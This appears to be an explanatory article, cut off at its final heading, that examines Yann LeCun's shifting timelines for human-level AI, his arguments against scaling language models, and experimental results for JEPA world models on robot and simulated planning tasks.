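# Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI will come from world models, not from scaling language models

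## What LeCun has predicted, and how it changed

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning. Deep learning is the method of training many-layered neural networks that most current AI uses. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025 and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He expects machines to eventually match people in every domain where people are good, but he doesn't expect this to come from large language models, the approach the industry currently favours.

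A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, and then usually trained further on feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Scaling means giving such a model more parameters, data and computation while keeping the same basic design. LeCun instead expects human-level AI to come from world models. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action, so a machine can use one to compare the likely results of several actions before it acts.

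He gave the fullest version of the forecast in December 2025, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He said that, in the most optimistic view, work on world models would bring machines close to human "or maybe dog intelligence" within five to ten years. A machine about as intelligent as a dog would seem to satisfy that forecast. If an obstacle turns up that nobody sees yet, which he called very likely, getting there could take twenty years or more.

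### Human-level AI and advanced machine intelligence

How much the dog matters depends on LeCun's terms, which have changed. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a dialogue with James Manyika of Google in the journal Daedalus, he distinguishes advanced machine intelligence (AMI) from human-level AI. AMI is the kind of intelligence that animals and humans have. It need not be human-level, because in his view other animals are already very smart. Human-level AI means systems with all the capabilities of humans, and perhaps better ones in some domains. He avoids the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he considers human intelligence specialised. He argues that evolution fitted it to survival, and that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. At a Paris event in February 2025, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his team pronounced AMI like *ami*, the French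 word for friend.

He was less careful in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he treated AGI, human-level AI and AMI as three names for one thing, "whatever you want to call it", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. His older remarks about AMI may therefore refer to human-level AI or to something well short of it. In late 2023, he thought "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI would likely arrive years before human-level AI, according to OODA Loop, a technology news digest. If his best case from December 2025 reaches only dog-level AI, human-level AI would take more than ten years even if nothing goes wrong.

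LeCun gives no test for either term. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, he argued that no series of tests could settle whether machines are more intelligent than humans, since machines already win on a growing number of narrow tasks. He looks instead for the ability to learn new skills very quickly and to do some tasks without any training (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). The closest he comes to a criterion is two everyday examples he has repeated for years. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a 10-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt. These are useful markers, but a machine that passed both would not have matched humans in every domain, so people could still argue for a long time about whether the forecast had come true.

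### From Meta to AMI Labs

On 11 November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta and start a company. In his public announcement, LeCun wrote that the startup would continue the AMI programme he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR (Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab), at New York University and elsewhere, according to Fortune (2025). The company took its name from the programme, and its goal was to build systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions. LeCun became executive chairman and kept his professorship in New York. Alexandre LeBrun moved from the health-technology company Nabla to become chief executive, and Nabla got first access to the startup's world models.

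AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation on 10 March 2026, according to the blog post *The Billion-Dollar Disagreement* (2026). Its backers include investor Mark Cuban, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and French telecommunications billionaire Xavier Niel, and it planned offices in Paris, Montreal, Singapore and New York, according to *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*.

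LeCun therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that world models will overtake LLMs, which is a reason to treat his more recent statements with some caution. But that interest does not explain the view itself, which he held for years at Meta while the company was spending heavily on its own LLMs. He also has not moved his dates for human-level AI closer since investors arrived. Three weeks after the funding round, he gave one of his more cautious estimates in a lecture at Brown University (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

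### His dates for human-level AI

Two of LeCun's older remarks put human-level AI decades away. He made the earlier one in a speech at New York University on 5 April 2017. Castellanos (2017) reported it in The Wall Street Journal the next day, in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, but "decades" is the reporter's paraphrase. In the words OODA Loop quotes from the speech, LeCun said only that researchers were "still quite far" from AGI and that nobody needed to worry about a secretive company solving it in five years.

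The other remark comes from a keynote in Hong Kong. The host university's announcement, HKUST's *AI NEW HORIZONS 2023* (2023), dates it to 18 November 2023. The university's report of the event gives his timeline as "years or decades". IBTimes UK's *AI Will Take "Decades" to Reach Human-Level Intelligence, Says Godfather of AI* left out "years", the shorter end of that range.

The record of LeCun's later statements is better but uneven. Transcripts preserve his wording in the Fridman interview, at the India summit, in a January 2025 session at Davos (the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*) and in a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic (Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025)). A May 2022 statement comes from a blog's repost, *Human Level AI* (2022). TechCrunch's account of a talk at the Hudson Forum, *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key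 to ‘human-level AI’* (2024), quotes him directly. Two other estimates are available here only in paraphrase, so their exact wording deserves less weight. One, from a May 2024 interview with the Financial Times, appears in OODA Loop's *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*. The other, from a panel at Johns Hopkins University, appears in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*.

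| Date | Occasion | His estimate for human-level AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Speech, New York University | Decades away (paraphrase) | Castellanos |
| May 2022 | Written statement | None: "we can't predict how long" | *Human Level AI* |
| November 2023 | Keynote, Hong Kong | "Years or decades" (host's report) | HKUST |
| March 2024 | Lex Fridman interview | "At least a decade and probably much more" | Lex Fridman Podcast |
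| May 2024 | Financial Times interview | His approach could take 10 years (paraphrase) | OODA Loop |
| October 2024 | Report of Hudson Forum talk | "Years to decades"; for his whole design to work, years "if not a decade" | *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* |
| Around the turn of 2025 | Panel, Johns Hopkins | Several years, not decades (paraphrase) | The Decoder |
| January 2025 | Davos session | Not within two years | World Economic Forum |
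| July 2025 | Talk with Nicholas Thompson | "Possibly within the next decade"; at least five years just to be on a good path, "probably more" | Digital Watch |
| December 2025 | The Information Bottleneck | Five to ten years at best, for human or perhaps dog intelligence; twenty or more if an obstacle appears | The podcast |
| February 2026 | AI summit, India | "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine" | Digital Watch |
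| April 2026 | Lecture, Brown University | Within five years, at the very best, a conviction that the path is good | Brown University |

LeCun's estimates are more consistent than they look, because each one starts from a different year. "Decades" in 2017, if it means at least two, gives 2037 or later. "At least a decade" in March 2024 gives 2034 or later. Five to ten years from December 2025 gives the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. His earliest date is now about six years sooner than it was in 2017 and three or four years sooner than in March 2024, though part of that change may come from counting dog-level intelligence. The far end of his range has not come closer, since twenty years from December 2025 is 2045.

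Unlike LeCun's other forecasts, the Johns Hopkins remark rules out a wait of decades, which he had called possible only a few months earlier and has called possible several times since. The remark is a paraphrase from a panel discussion, so it seems unwise to infer that he changed his mind.

Most of the confusion about LeCun's dates comes from his five-year figure. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, he said that after five years, if all goes well, researchers might know that they have the right approach. They would then still have to build the system. He made a similar distinction at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in 2025, where, as Social Media Today quotes him, he described a widespread hope of having within a decade or so "a blueprint that might eventually reach human level intelligence". He has not estimated how long it would take to get from that blueprint to a working system.

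Summaries of LeCun's forecasts easily lose his qualifications. In its summary introducing the full transcript of the July 2025 conversation, Digital Watch described him as optimistic that human-level AI "could be achieved within 5-10 years". In the transcript, LeCun says five years is the shortest time he can imagine for being on a good path and ten years is a possibility, then immediately adds that it will probably take longer.

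### His dates for the next architecture

LeCun separately predicts when world-model systems will work or will replace LLMs. This paradigm forecast has earlier dates than his forecast of human-level AI, and it could come true long before human-level AI arrives, or even if human-level AI never arrives.

In 2020 LeCun told Rosenbush (2020), in *Facebook AI Chief Pushes the Technology's Limits*, that the next decade or two might bring an attempt at a machine that learns how the world works from video, audio and text. His forecast at Davos in January 2025 was much bolder. He expected a new paradigm for AI architectures to emerge within three to five years and gave LLMs a "shelf life" of about the same length. Within five years, he said, "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system.

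That puts the window between January 2028 and January 2030, whereas the 2020 remark pointed to the 2030s. LeCun has brought his paradigm forecast forward faster than his forecast for human-level AI.

LeCun's "three to five years" at Davos depended on his and his colleagues' plan succeeding on the timetable they hoped for. He was predicting systems with "some level of common sense" that could plan and could learn by watching the world and interacting with it. In the same session he denied that human-level AI would arrive within two years. Reading "three to five years" as his date for human-level AI gives a much earlier forecast than any he has made, and makes his later talk of ten or twenty years look like a retreat.

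LeCun has made a strong and a weak version of the claim about LLMs. Later in the Davos session he said flatly that LLMs would not be with us in five years. By July 2025 he still saw a role for them, because they are very good at turning thoughts into language, but some other component would do the thinking. He should be held to the weaker version, though even that is open to dispute. When Thompson asked whether LLMs would never reach human intelligence, LeCun answered that something would, and that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". Suppose a laboratory reaches human-level AI with a system that still has a language model at its centre but adds a lot of machinery for search, memory and video. LeCun could call this a new architecture, while the laboratory could call it a scaled LLM with additions. His forecast about what will not produce human-level AI is clearest when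 it concerns scaling LLMs with the basic design unchanged, and weaker as a prediction about what companies will call their products.

### What moved and what stayed

LeCun's remarks suggest why the near end of his forecast moved closer. In May 2022 he declined to give any date. He wrote that some of the missing concepts might be found soon, but that researchers did not know how many they lacked and so could not say how long the work would take. In March 2024, when Meta had just published V-JEPA, a video version of his proposed joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), he told Fridman that he was more excited about the field's direction than he had been in ten years. He saw "a path towards potentially human-level intelligence" and hoped to make some progress along it before he had to retire.

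A visible path gives some basis for a best case but does little to limit the worst case, and LeCun's reasoning about the worst case has hardly changed. In the Fridman interview he mentioned problems "that we're not seeing right now", and in July and December 2025 he also spoke of unseen obstacles. At Brown he said that for 70 years AI had always proved harder than researchers thought. That is a reasonable argument that human-level AI could take much longer than his best case, but it gives no basis for a particular number, so his twenty years is best read as "much longer" rather than as a calculation. He was 65 or a little older when he said in India that human-level AI might not come in his lifetime, which is consistent with a wait of twenty years.

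LeCun's view of scaling has not changed. He wrote in 2022 that more scale is "necessary but not sufficient", and he repeated the phrase to Fridman in 2024. In April 2024, according to The Next Web (2024), he called the LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. Headlines quoted only the last phrase, and in July 2025 he complained to Thompson that he had never called LLMs a dead end in general, only for anyone who wants human-level AI. The 2024 quotation supports him. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he argued against LLMs again at the RAISE summit in July 2026.

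He has just as consistently denied that human-level AI will arrive as a single event. He told both Fridman and the audience in India that no one will discover one secret and switch on the result. He expects progress to be continuous, with machines reaching the intelligence of a cat or a parrot before that of a person. The dog in his December 2025 forecast is one of these earlier stages. If progress is gradual, the forecast won't come true on a single day, so the difference between ten years and fifteen is less sharp than it appears.

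LeCun's most recent major statement on the subject keeps the condition but leaves out the date. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from LLMs, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). That article, a Chinese summary of The Korea Herald's coverage, gives no date for human-level AI. In the same talk, he acknowledged that AI can now prove mathematical theorems and pass professional examinations, but said that robots still cannot do chores that a ten-year-old can do, as 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reported.

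## The theoretical arguments for the forecast

LeCun has made four main arguments that scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI. They concern how much data text contains, how errors build up in long answers, whether LLMs can plan, and why video is hard to predict. Planning and video are the two reasons he gives under the heading "Scaling is not enough" in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the position paper that also describes JEPA. Even if all four arguments hold, they support only his claim about LLMs, since JEPA could fail as well.

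### How much a child sees

LeCun made the data comparison at Harvard in March 2024, in his slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). A typical LLM was trained on text that a person would need 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, but by LeCun's estimate the child's optic nerves have carried 50 times more data than the LLM was trained on. He revised the figures in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025) and again in *World Models* (2026), his slides for the Brown lecture.

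| | March 2024 | September 2025 and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 trillion bytes | 90 trillion bytes |
| Rate of each of 2 million nerve fibres | 10 bytes per second | 1 byte per second |
| Both optic nerves together | 20 megabytes per second | 2 megabytes per second |
| Total for the child | 1,100 trillion bytes | 110 trillion bytes |
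| Child's data relative to the LLM's | About 50 times | About 1.2 times |

The largest change is a tenfold cut in the rate of each nerve fibre, which the slides don't explain. With the old rate, the child would still have seen about 12 times as much data as the LLM. LeCun still concludes that the child has seen more, but a 20% lead means little when one of the inputs changed by a factor of ten in eighteen months.

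The 2024 version supported the argument that text contains far less data than a child takes in, so a system that learns only from text must miss most of what the child learns. The revised figures no longer support that argument, but they do show that sensory data is plentiful. A few years of seeing provide as much data as nearly all the text that LLM developers have collected, and LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. This is a good reason to train AI on video, but not to give up the LLM design, because a developer could try to train a similar model on video.

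The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Fridman objected in their 2024 interview that language is already highly compressed, whereas one moment of vision looks much like the next. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and imagine, and that most knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world. He may well be right, but the byte count is not evidence that text leaves this knowledge out. His own design, JEPA, strengthens Fridman's objection because it is supposed to discard most visual detail as irrelevant or unpredictable. A child must therefore learn far less from visual data than the raw number of bytes suggests.

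### How errors build up

An LLM writes one token at a time and uses each token as input for the next, a procedure called autoregression. LeCun assumed in 2024 that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" and said only a major redesign could fix the problem.

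An answer of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) is correct 37% of the time if *e* is 0.001, and about once in 23,000 attempts if *e* is 0.01.

However, the formula holds only if *e* stays the same throughout the answer, whatever the model has already written. LeCun added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the slide in 2025 and left the formula out of his Brown slides in 2026.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that every token carries the same risk of error. They argue that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, determine whether an answer is coherent, and they cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carried a 1% risk of error, the answer would be correct about 40% of the time. But this only slows the exponential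 decay, since with 900 key tokens in 10,000 the figure falls to about 0.01%. Accuracy avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that it does, but they have not fitted their model to data, and if the share stayed at 9%, the number of key tokens would grow in proportion to length.

The stronger reply is that models can repair mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, corrects it in the fifth and gets the right result. In LeCun's terms, the output never left the set of correct answers, because a correct ending was still possible. So *e* must be the rate of mistakes that the model never undoes, which could be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the same problem, assumes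 that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

It is less clear how well models correct their mistakes when nothing external points them out. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of LLM agents on long tasks, reports that this kind of self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse, although some papers find gains under narrower conditions. In one comparison of three models, the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%, though the strongest had far fewer errors to correct. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) adds that mistakes already in a model's output make further mistakes more likely. This contradicts LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't help LLMs, because the chance of a flawless answer stays the same and an answer that already contains a mistake becomes harder to correct.

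Outside feedback makes repair much easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a separate program could check each step and make the model backtrack when one fails. This is practical for code and formal proofs, which a machine can test. LeCun grants that AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, tasks where an unrepaired error rate of 1% per token would be ruinous. His formula is a good reason to distrust long answers that nobody checks, but it does not set a limit on what LLMs can do when their work is checked.

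### Whether LLMs can plan

LeCun uses "planning" to mean predicting the results of possible actions and searching for the sequence that best reaches a goal. He argues that an LLM does neither. It performs a fixed number of computational steps for each token, according to his 2024 slides, and it starts an answer before working out the rest of it. He told Fridman that LLMs can reason and plan, if at all, only "in a very primitive way".

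Bachmann and Nagarajan found that ordinary LLM training can prevent a model from learning to plan. They built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step requires planning, because every later point has just one onward link. During training, the model sees the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one. It can therefore get each later step right by looking up the next link, without considering the goal, so it gets little practice at working out the first step. Both architectures they tried failed at the puzzle.

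This supports LeCun better than the error formula does, because checking an answer afterwards does not teach the model a plan it never learned. But in some settings, training the LLM to predict several tokens at once solved the problem without a world model.

Reasoning models are a more direct challenge. They write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can spend more computation on a harder question. Some systems also generate many candidate answers and select the best, which LeCun accepts involves search. He told Manyika that "a pure LLM" does no search, but that some systems use an LLM to propose sequences of tokens and a second network to rate them. He compared this to programs that play chess and Go, and said that such systems are no longer pure LLMs. His claim that LLMs cannot search therefore covers fewer systems than his listeners might assume.

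The remaining disagreement is about how far this kind of search can go, which depends on having a good way to rate the candidates. A computer can run a program or check a proof, but it can check a plan for loading a dishwasher only if it can predict what will happen to the plates. LeCun also expects a world model to make search more efficient, because the system could calculate which small change to an action would improve the result, without trying candidates one by one. Yet he says in his position paper that this may fail when the choices are abrupt or all-or-nothing, and the planner would then need methods such as tree search, which game-playing programs already use. His argument is strong for physical tasks and much weaker for mathematics and programming.

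### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun illustrates uncertainty in prediction with a car that approaches a fork in the road and could take either branch. An LLM handles uncertainty about the next word by assigning a probability to every token in a finite dictionary. A model that predicts the next frame of a video cannot do this for every possible frame, because there are too many. Even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^9,864 possible versions.

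If the model has to give a single prediction, it does best on average by blending the possibilities. For example, if the car is equally likely to go left or right at a fork, and training penalizes the squared error of each pixel, the best single prediction is a faint car on both branches. Even if the model knew which way the car would turn, it could not predict every leaf on the trees beside the road. LeCun told Manyika that a probability distribution over all possible frames is "mathematically intractable".

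The number of possible frames is not enough to prove this, because a page of text also has an astronomical number of possible versions, and LLMs handle that number by predicting one token at a time. Researchers have cut video into small patches and treated the patches as tokens, but LeCun objects on practical grounds that "it doesn't work that well". Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, do not need to write out a distribution.

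LeCun argues that a model can generate convincing video without being useful for planning. A video generator needs to produce only one plausible future, while a planner must predict how the future depends on its actions. For planning, effort spent predicting details such as the movement of leaves is wasted. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some mathematical support. In its analysis, a small representation loses information but needs less data to learn well. Predicting the raw input is the extreme case, which loses no information but has the largest error from limited data. This trade-off favours LeCun's approach when data is scarce, but it does not show that predicting pixels must fail.

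### How a JEPA learns

LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of the future that omits hard-to-predict details, such as how leaves move in the wind. He presents his 2022 paper as a vision and says that he is combining ideas into one design, almost all of them from earlier work.

A JEPA starts with two clips, one of the car before the fork and one from a few seconds later. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each clip into a list of numbers. Suppose there are only two numbers, the car's distance in metres to the right of its original line and its distance in metres along the road. The first clip becomes (0, 0). The second becomes roughly (−5, 30) if the car went left and (5, 30) if it went right. In a real JEPA, the numbers have no such labels, because the encoder learns what to represent. There are also many more of them. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*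 (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses 512.

A second network, the predictor, estimates the later numbers from the earlier ones. The first clip does not show which way the car will turn, so the predictor also receives a latent variable, an extra input that represents information missing from that clip. In this example, the latent variable is 0 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn.

The loss is the distance between the predicted numbers and the numbers that the encoder produces from the second clip. If the car ends up at (−4.8, 30.5), the squared distance is 0.29 for the prediction "left" and 96.29 for "right". The system chooses the value of the latent variable that gives the smaller loss, and training then adjusts the networks to reduce that loss further. Because the system compares representations, ignoring the leaves does not increase the loss.

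The system could reach zero loss without learning anything about cars. If the encoder turned every clip into (0, 0), the predictor could always output (0, 0) and be correct. LeCun prevents this failure, called collapse, with regularization, which adds terms to the loss that penalize uninformative representations. In VICReg, the method he describes in most detail, one term makes each number vary across a batch of examples, so cars in different places cannot all become (0, 0). Another discourages the numbers from duplicating one another. The latent variable also needs a limit on how much information it can hold. Otherwise, it could hold a full description of the later scene, and the predictor could copy that and ignore the first clip.

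Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) give some theoretical support for this kind of regularization in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* They prove that LeJEPA, a newer JEPA that makes its representations follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, recovers the variables that govern a scene, up to a linear transformation, in a broad class of worlds where the same rules and random noise drive every change. This supports the positive half of the forecast, because a planner needs the right variables, but it does not show that real traffic belongs to that class of worlds.

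### How a JEPA plans

In the example so far, another driver chose the turn. When the machine drives, the turn is its own action, and the predictor takes that action as an input, which makes the JEPA a world model. The machine therefore has to learn what its actions do, but ordinary video of traffic does not record anyone's steering commands. LeCun says the main open question is how much a machine can learn by watching and how much it has to learn by acting.

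In the 2022 paper, the planner minimizes a general objective function, which can include penalties for danger. LeCun's 2025 slides simplify this to the distance to a goal. The machine receives its goal as a picture of the car on the left branch, which the encoder turns into (−5, 30). It proposes a series of steering and pedal commands, runs the predictor through all of them, and measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal. A plan that ends at (5, 30) has a squared distance of 100, and one that ends at (−4, 30) has a squared distance of 1. The machine adjusts the commands to reduce the distance, carries out the first one, looks at the road again and repeats the process. Engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the model from data.

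But distance can be a poor guide. Suppose the car has taken the right branch by mistake. The left branch is only ten metres away across the grass, but the road to it leads back through the fork. Destrade and colleagues, who include LeCun, write that the distance to a goal can have "numerous local minima", positions from which every small change increases the distance. They describe the planning ability of JEPAs as still limited, and try to improve it by training the representation so that distance reflects how many steps away the goal is.

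Errors also build up in a JEPA. In his 2026 slides, LeCun says that the planner applies the world model "auto-regressively", so each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, just as each token does in an LLM. Cui and colleagues prove an upper limit on planning error that grows in proportion to the number of steps. This limit is milder than LeCun's exponential formula for LLMs, but the two measure different things, and the limit assumes that each action has exactly one possible result. A JEPA limits the buildup mainly by observing its surroundings again after each action. An LLM can similarly catch errors by running its code and checking whether it works.

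For long tasks, LeCun proposes a stack of JEPAs. In driving, the lowest level predicts the car's exact path over the next few seconds, while a higher level predicts only which road the car will be on and roughly when it will arrive. At ten commands per second, an hour's drive takes 36,000 steps at the lowest level but perhaps thirty turns at the top. Each decision at the top, such as to be on the left branch in five seconds, becomes a goal for the level below.

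The number of possible futures can still grow very quickly. A driver with two choices at each of twenty forks, for example, could take more than a million routes. LeCun suggests searching only the promising ones, which is also how the LLM systems he described to Manyika keep their search manageable.

### Why the arguments give no date

In his 2022 paper, LeCun calls hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem". He does not explain how the machine would learn to divide a drive into turns. That task belongs to a module called the configurator, which he describes as "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. The first open question he lists is whether anyone can build a hierarchical JEPA and train it on video. He thought working through the obstacles would probably take "many years".

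If LeCun's arguments are right, researchers should build systems that learn from sensory data, ignore unpredictable detail, search over actions and plan at several levels. The arguments don't establish how many ideas are still missing, which is why he gave no date in May 2022. His best case of five to ten years is a judgement about the pace of research, so it has to be tested against how well these systems have worked so far.

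## What experiments and working systems show so far

The most direct test of LeCun's design on real robots came in June 2025 with *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), whose team included LeCun, then still at Meta. The team trained an encoder of up to 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representation of the hidden parts. This video came with no record of anyone's actions. The team then froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated by remote control, using the arm's recorded movements to teach it how each action changes the scene.

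### A JEPA on real robot arms

The team tested the model on robot arms of the same type in two laboratories absent from the training data, without training it further. Each goal was a photograph of the desired result. For comparison, the team also tested Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million recorded demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
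| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory. The box results are also odd, since the arm has to grasp a box before it can place one. Still, V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as Octo on every task after training on far less robot data. That supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn much of what it needs by watching.

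The team also tested LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is wasteful for planning. They adapted Cosmos, a video generator, to plan for the same arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it considered ten times as many candidate actions in each round of its search. This result clearly favors predicting representations, but the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had had much chance to improve it for that use.

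But the arm did very little planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, it looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the hand at most about 13 centimetres. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system worked towards the first for four actions, the second for ten and the final goal for four. The researchers had therefore already divided the task into steps, which is the part of planning that LeCun in 2022 called largely unsolved. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

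### Small models and small changes

LeCun's collaborators have since made JEPAs that take much less computing to train. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) presented a model with 15 million parameters that trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. They tested it on four simulated tasks: moving a dot between two rooms, positioning a two-jointed arm, pushing a T-shaped block into place, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They compared it mainly with PLDM, an earlier JEPA with a more complicated loss, and DINO-WM, which plans with features from a large, separately trained image model.

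LeWorldModel beat both rivals on the block and two-jointed arm tasks. It came slightly behind DINO-WM on the cube task and lost to both rivals on the two-room task, which was the simplest. It planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, mainly because it represents each image with about 200 times fewer tokens. This suggests that engineers can solve the problem of slow planning. The tasks were short, though, and in most of them the goal was a state that a recorded run had reached just 25 time steps after the starting point.

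In late May 2026, two preprints related to AMI's approach came out of LeCun's circle. One is a set of theorems, and the other mainly presents software for running experiments. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) oversold them as the approach's "sharpest technical test yet". In the first, Klindt and colleagues proved when a JEPA recovers the true variables of a scene. They checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard background results as given. They also proved that, within the class of worlds they studied, this recovery is possible only when the variables follow a bell curve.

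Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, report worse results in the software paper *stable-worldmodel*. They first confirmed that LeWorldModel succeeds 94% of the time at pushing the block under familiar conditions, then ran a harder version of the test and changed one visual feature at a time.

| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
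| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

A JEPA is supposed to ignore irrelevant detail such as background colour, but these models had apparently come to depend on that colour, perhaps because it never varied in training. The team also found that prediction error barely distinguished successful plans from failed ones. JEPAs are trained to reduce prediction error, so a model could keep getting better at prediction without becoming a better planner.

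Training on more varied video seems to help. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared encoders trained in different ways, each with the same kind of predictor added, on simulated manipulation tasks. With corrupted or partly blocked images, the newest V-JEPA model completed 83 of 180 episodes, VideoPrism completed 12, and VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, completed one. This is good evidence for LeCun's training objective, although the V-JEPA model still failed more than half the time. Letting the model keep learning while it acts is another remedy. In *AdaJEPA* (2026), a frozen world model failed in simulated mazes when the layout or the laws of motion changed, and light retraining during the test restored its success.

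### Longer tasks

In October 2026, AMI Labs addressed the problem of longer tasks in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which presents a working version of the stack of JEPAs that LeCun had proposed four years earlier. All five researchers, including LeCun, list AMI as an affiliation. Most earlier papers by AMI's staff had ties to former employers such as Meta, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026).

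The hardest test was a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk through a maze. A single JEPA succeeded 18% of the time, while a three-level H-JEPA reached 73% and used less computation for planning. The upper levels retained the ant's position but lost the pose of its legs, much as LeCun had predicted. A stack that used the same representation at every level did about half as well as the H-JEPA, so the more abstract representations seem to have helped.

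This partly answers the first open question in LeCun's 2022 paper, whether anyone could build and train such a stack. It does not show that the stack can work with many levels. Each level in H-JEPA takes steps twice as long as those of the level below. An hour's drive would need about ten doublings to go from tens of thousands of steps at the bottom to perhaps thirty at the top. Zhang and colleagues tried up to four levels, and the fourth did not improve on the third in the maze. Longer jumps between levels might work, but the researchers chose the jumps themselves, and the system did not learn how to divide up a task. In robot manipulation, where everything in the scene changes at a similar speed, the upper levels discarded little detail. The team tested plans for real robots only against recorded video.

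In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA to imitate recorded actions as well as predict their results. The imitation part generates initial plans, and the world model refines them. The system averaged 93.5% success on ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. With goals 100 steps away, it averaged 46.2% on four of the tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. It therefore still failed more than half the time at a distance that would be short for an animal.

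Making world models larger may improve them further. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which French Tech Journal also links to AMI, trained a predictor with 8 billion parameters on data from several kinds of robot. It reports the first scaling law for a JEPA that held up when extended to larger models. This matters for the forecast's claim about world models because it suggests that developers can improve them predictably by spending more on them, as they have done with LLMs. The scaling law does not show whether the improvement will continue until a model matches a dog's intelligence.

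### How far this is from a dog

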